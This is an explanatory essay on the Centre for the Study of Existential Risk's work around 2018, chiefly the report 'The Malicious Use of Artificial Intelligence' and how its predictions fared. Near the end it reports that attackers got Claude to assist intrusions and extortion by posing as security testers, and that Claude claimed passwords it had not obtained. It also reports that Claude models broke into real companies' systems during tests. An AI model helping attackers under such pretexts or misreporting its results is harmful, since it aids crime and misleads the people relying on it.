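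Research on general AI in 2018 now looks like useful preparation, not premature work. By late 2026 general-purpose AI systems could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. The worry about attention is still reasonable, because dramatic future dangers can draw attention away from people whom AI is harming now. But Aicardi and colleagues' distinction between specialised and general AI matters less, because many present harms come from general-purpose systems, and the same research can sometimes address both present harms and future dangers.

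### A parliamentary group for future generations

In another paper in the special issue, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan surveyed how various countries represent the interests of people not yet born, and recommended an All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in the UK. The paper led directly to the group's start in January 2018. All-party groups are informal associations of members of both Houses of Parliament and have no power to make law.

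Accounts differ on who created the group. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh credited the paper's authors, and CSER reported that it had supported Cambridge students in launching the group. The University of Cambridge later wrote that CSER researchers had created it with MPs and peers. The university wrote this in a submission to a national assessment that rewards research for its effects outside academia, so it had a reason to emphasise the centre's role. CSER certainly did a good deal of the work, since it provided the group's secretariat in the first year.

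The group held five events in Parliament on managing technological risks, with CSER researchers among the speakers. In late 2019 it opened an inquiry into long-term thinking in policymaking. John Bird, a member of the House of Lords who became the group's co-chair that year, led a campaign for a Future Generations Bill. According to the university, he confirmed that neither the campaign nor the draft bill would have existed without CSER's work.

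An informal group was a modest way to represent future people, but its modesty may have been an advantage. Drawing on a paper from the 2016 conference, Barnes had noted that bodies with too much political power were more likely to be dismantled after an election, and that less ambitious ones lasted longer.

### Output by 2018 and an outside review

CSER's results took time to appear. In spring 2017, CSER (2017) still described its projects as beginning to "bear fruit". *Futures* received the classification paper that May and accepted it the following February. For the six months to about May 2018, CSER reported seventeen papers, a book, three workshops, four public lectures and a second conference.

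That conference took place at Jesus College on 17 and 18 April 2018. The Templeton grant supported it, and the Hauser-Raspe Foundation helped pay for the workshops, according to CSER. An artist who attended wrote in *Outside Jesus College, Cambridge, April 2018* (2018) that the organisers had invited about eighty people. The theme was the difficulty of existential risk research: how to evaluate it, what counts as evidence, how wide its scope should be and how to communicate it. Speakers gave talks in the mornings and everyone joined workshops in the afternoons. Seth Baum presented a model of the probability of nuclear war, and Karin Kuhlemann compared "sexy" risks such as climate change with neglected ones such as overpopulation and the disappearance of insects.

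At the end of 2018 an independent reviewer, who compared AI safety organisations every year for potential donors, gave CSER a mixed assessment. CSER had published more than in earlier years, when the reviewer had criticised its lack of output, but its choice of topics seemed "somewhat eclectic", which might make it less effective. The reviewer broadly accepted Currie's argument that scientific careers reward caution while existential risk research needs creativity, but thought that research on some risks, such as solar flares, might mainly need diligence. A paper by Avin on awarding research grants by lottery seemed to the reviewer only distantly related to existential risk.

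The reviewer also compared CSER with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small group led by Baum that covered a similar range of dangers. CSER's annual budget was around $1 million, while the institute spent about $140,000 in 2018 and had one full-time researcher. The reviewer was not sure that the institute had produced less than CSER, and so decided to donate to the institute.

The reviewer assessed only part of CSER's work, looking mainly at papers on AI and making little attempt to value workshops or advice to governments. The reviewer acknowledged that the focus on AI affected organisations with wider interests. The reviewer also doubted that politicians could do much for AI safety, so CSER was unlikely to get much credit for its work in Parliament.

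Ó hÉigeartaigh thanked the reviewer and listed fourteen more publications by CSER researchers. He labelled only two as about AI. Others dealt with the conservation of waterbirds, the environmental costs of high-yield farming and the protection of disaster victims in China and Japan. The list showed that CSER had been more productive than the review suggested, but it also supported the complaint about eclectic topics.

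Another reader asked him which work best represented CSER's aims. He chose the classification paper, the bioengineering scan, the paper that led to the parliamentary group and the report on malicious uses of AI. He hoped for more research that offered new ways to analyse risks or led to recommendations CSER could help carry out. He did not respond to the comparison of costs.

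## What did the 2018 report on malicious use of AI say, and how has it held up?

Ó hÉigeartaigh chose four pieces of work to represent CSER, including a 100-page report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) argued that AI would make many attacks cheaper, better targeted and harder to trace unless defences improved. Criminals and state hackers have since used AI in roughly the ways predicted in the report, although the clearest cases came after the five years it covered. Its predictions about robots and politics are harder to judge.

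### A workshop and a year of drafting

Work on the report began at "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired it, and CFI helped organise it. The 36 listed participants included AI researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, specialists in drones and autonomous weapons, and CSER's co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

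On the first day, participants heard presentations on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then discussed threats and possible defences in small groups. On the second day, a smaller group agreed that somebody should write a research agenda, and voted on which defensive measures seemed useful and feasible. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft and sent it to all the attendees and to outside experts. A grant from the Future of Life Institute paid for part of the work.

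According to *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018), the final version appeared in February 2018 with 26 authors from 14 institutions. Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Simon Beard and Haydn Belfield were from CSER, and Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei were from OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory. Ten of the authors were not on the workshop's list of participants, including two researchers from the security company Endgame who had studied how AI could evade security software.

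Brundage told Reuters that there had been "a gap in the literature" on malicious use, according to ITPro's *Hackers could 'weaponise AI', with devastating consequences*. Much of the existing work on AI's harms dealt with unintended ones, such as biased algorithms. The report defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It covered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or was plausible within five years, by about February 2023. It left out accidents, mass unemployment and races in which competing developers neglect safety, which its authors considered real and urgent dangers that needed separate study.

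The publicity was less careful about dates. The University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* said the warning was about the coming decade.

### Why AI would help attackers

The argument started from six properties of AI:

- It is dual use. Software that finds flaws in a program can help its owner to fix them or an attacker to exploit them.
- It is efficient and scalable. Once somebody has trained a face recognition system, it can monitor many cameras for much less than human analysts would cost.
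- It can exceed human ability, as it already had in chess and Go.
- It can make attackers more anonymous and more distant from their victims. Someone who kills with an autonomous weapon need not be at the scene.
- It spreads quickly. Researchers often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks.
- It has weaknesses of its own. Changing a few pixels can make an AI system misread a stop sign that any driver would recognise.

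Brundage and colleagues expected existing threats to expand because more people could carry out attacks, do so more often and profit from a wider range of victims. One example was spear phishing, in which a fraudster researches a particular person and writes a message designed to deceive them. In ordinary phishing, the fraudster sends everyone the same crude message. Attackers therefore usually have to choose between reaching many people and sending each one a convincing message.

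An example with invented numbers shows how AI could weaken this trade-off. Suppose a fraudster has 100 hours. A crude message sent to a million people fools one in 100,000, or ten people. A personal message takes two hours to research and write, so the fraudster can reach only 50 people, and if one in ten believes it, it fools five. If software cuts the work to one minute per person, the fraudster can reach 6,000 people in the same time. Even if the automated messages are only half as convincing, they fool 300.

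More people also become worth targeting. On the same invented numbers, trying to steal £200 from someone by hand has an expected gain of £20 for two hours' work, and a skilled fraudster might not bother. With the software, the expected gain is only £10, but the attempt takes a minute.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted new threats where AI could do something that people could not, such as imitate a stranger's voice convincingly or steer every drone in a large swarm. It said that defenders who adopted AI would also create new targets, since an attacker might trick the AI itself. It predicted that the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

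### Computers, robots and politics

Brundage and colleagues applied this reasoning to three kinds of security. For digital security, they had evidence from experiments but knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. Security researchers had built a system that wrote tweets tailored to each reader's interests, and many readers clicked on the links. But the winner of a 2016 contest between automated hacking programs had done poorly against human experts.

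On physical security, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* focused mainly on the threat from drones and other commercial robots. It predicted that attackers would have an advantage for some time, because defences such as radar and nets are expensive and cannot cover every crowded place. It also pointed out that DJI alone had about 70% of the consumer drone market, so governments could set standards for a few manufacturers much more easily than for everyone who writes AI software.

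Political security covered surveillance, propaganda and faked recordings. Many authoritarian governments could already collect data on most of their citizens, but it cost too much to make good use of it. AI could pick out the few people or video clips worth an official's attention. Convincing fakes could spread lies and also help guilty people dismiss genuine recordings. While the report was being written, internet users began to circulate "deepfakes", then mostly pornographic videos with another person's face added. The report treated these as an early sign that people might stop trusting video evidence.

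*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* did not predict whether attackers or defenders would win in the long run, and its authors disagreed about a good deal. They thought defences would probably succeed where the solution was visible, needed little coordination and suited the interests of those who had to pay for it. They expected large companies and governments to be able to protect themselves, while small firms, poor countries and individuals would depend on protection built into the products they used, as with spam filters. They also thought protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking.

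### Four recommendations

Brundage and colleagues made four general recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on malicious uses.
- AI researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they study, and warn the relevant people when they foresee harm.
- The field should borrow good practices from older ones such as computer security.
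- More kinds of people should join the discussion, including businesses, ethicists and the public.

The first two recommendations were meant to prevent a vicious circle that had worried people at the workshop. Policymakers who do not understand the technology may write bad rules. Researchers who fear bad rules, or damage to their field's reputation, may then avoid talking to policymakers about misuse.

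*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also proposed four areas for research. The first was learning from cybersecurity, for example through red teaming, in which an organisation has experts attack its own systems to find weak points. The others were different degrees of openness in publishing, a culture of responsibility among AI researchers, and technical and policy solutions such as privacy protection or monitoring who buys specialised computing hardware.

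Few people would object to the report's four recommendations, partly because they committed nobody to anything specific. A government could accept them all and change very little. The report's stated aim was to draw attention to ideas worth investigating and avoid detailed proposals that might prove unworkable, which was reasonable with no real attacks to study. The proposal about openness was more contentious.

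### Should researchers publish less?

In 2018 AI researchers normally put their papers online for anyone to read, often with the code. This let others check and build on their work, but it also helped criminals. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication or withhold part of a result. This was already customary in computer security, where someone who discovers a dangerous flaw usually tells the software's maker first and publishes after the maker has had time to fix it.

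A developer can publish a vague description of an AI system, an outline of the method, or the full code and trained model with instructions. The less the developer shares, the more skill and computing power other people need to reproduce the system. Sharing less hinders attackers, but also honest researchers, including those who look for security flaws.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" suggested assessing the risks of some research before publication, or sharing it only with organisations that met certain security and ethical standards. It also discussed "central access", in which customers use an AI system on the developer's computers without receiving a copy. The developer can then limit how fast anyone uses it and forbid harmful uses. The report acknowledged that a determined attacker might still steal the code, or reconstruct the system by sending it many questions and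 studying the answers.

Secrecy also suits companies. A firm that wants to keep a discovery from its competitors can say that publishing it would be dangerous, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether this is true. The report anticipated this objection. It said that nobody should use the risk of misuse as an excuse for more secrecy than it requires, and that organisations that restrict publication should do so openly and give their reasons so that others can judge them.

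This safeguard is rather weak. Outsiders often need the withheld details to judge whether withholding them was justified, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* proposed no body to inspect them on the public's behalf. Central access also gives more power to the companies that control the systems. Some workshop participants thought such concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI, but the report put it outside its scope. The report therefore recommended exploring central access without fully examining one of the main dangers of that approach, although it listed the question for further research.

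### Parliament and OpenAI respond

Two months later, a House of Lords committee considered the same question. Researchers from CFI told the committee that about 1% of AI research on applications with a high risk of misuse should stay unpublished, according to its report, *AI in the UK* (2018). Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, preferred principles and guidelines to definite rules. He pointed out that 3D printing can produce illegal guns but has also led to major medical advances.

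The committee recommended that universities and research councils fund AI projects only if applicants explained how others might misuse the work and how they would prevent it. In June the UK Government's *AI in the UK* (2018) reported that UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, agreed. But the funder said its existing ethical reviews would take the concerns into account, so the recommendation may have changed little. The government also promised to consider the risks of AI when it wrote its strategy for cybersecurity research.

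It is unclear how much of this was due to the February report. Belfield wrote in *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence* that the Lords' report had "featured" the February report, and that its authors had since advised several governments and companies. But the committee's passages on criminal misuse cited written evidence from FHI and the committee's conversation with CFI. People in the same small group of Oxford and Cambridge centres clearly influenced the committee, but they might have done so without publishing the report.

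Belfield also mentioned OpenAI's decision not to publish the full details of GPT-2, a system that generated text. This decision is more closely connected to the report. OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it was withholding the largest version because of possible malicious use, and Amodei was an author of both the GPT-2 paper and the 2018 report. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay had few downsides, but GPT-2 was probably too weak to be a good test of whether withholding a model prevents harm.

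### Eight years of evidence

The predictions are hard to score because "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" gave no probabilities and described its scenarios as illustrations of what could happen. Most of the predictions also assumed that defences would not improve enough. If an attack never became common, the prediction could have been wrong, or people could have taken the report's advice.

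The predictions about cybercrime have held up best, though they took a while to come true. By early 2024, a year after the report's five-year period ended, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said attackers were using AI. The National Crime Agency added that criminals were developing their own generative AI and selling access to it, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. This fits the prediction that AI would let less skilled people carry out attacks.

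Stronger evidence came in 2025 from Anthropic, an AI company that Amodei and Clark had helped to found. In August it reported that one criminal had used its Claude model for data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The attackers got Claude to help by pretending to be security testers, which also exploited a weakness in the AI, as the 2018 report had predicted.

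Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks to become harder to attribute, but the November case fits that prediction less well. The attackers used a commercial service, so Anthropic could study their accounts and work out who they probably were. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on private computers leaves no such record with the developer.

The report's warning about smaller organisations also looks justified. In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre predicted a growing divide between systems that could keep up with AI-assisted threats and a large number that could not. It is still uncertain whether AI has helped attackers more than defenders overall, since defenders use it to find and repair the same flaws.

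Convincing fake images and recordings arrived roughly when the 2018 report expected. It emphasised their political uses, but the best-documented harm has been to individuals. In 2024 POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, described numerous cases of people sharing fake pornography of real individuals, mostly women. The Online Safety Act 2023 had made sharing it a crime, and Parliament made creating it a crime in 2025. In January 2026 the regulator Ofcom began investigating the social network X after users used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people. Political fakes have also become common, but it is much harder to show that they changed an election or made people trust genuine recordings less.

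The evidence for the report's predictions about robots is weaker. Belfield cited the drone that disrupted Gatwick airport in 2018 and an alleged drone attack on Venezuela's president the same year, but neither is evidence that an attacker used AI. Small drones have since become common weapons, especially in Ukraine, where people have piloted most of them. Terrorists have not routinely used autonomous robots as weapons, either because the report overestimated the danger or because simpler weapons still work well enough.

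*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was right that developers would increasingly restrict access to powerful AI. Many leading companies now keep their best models on their own computers, an arrangement close to the central access that the report described. In the Anthropic cases, this let the company detect and ban the attackers, but only after they had used the model to do harm.

Such restrictions may only delay misuse, because other developers publish models that anyone can download. Even a short delay could be valuable if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the closed models find.

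Some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 fall outside the report's definition of malicious use. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Nobody had intended to harm the companies, so these were accidents, which Brundage and colleagues had left to AI safety researchers. The incidents are still relevant because a criminal with access to the same models could try to break into companies' systems on purpose.
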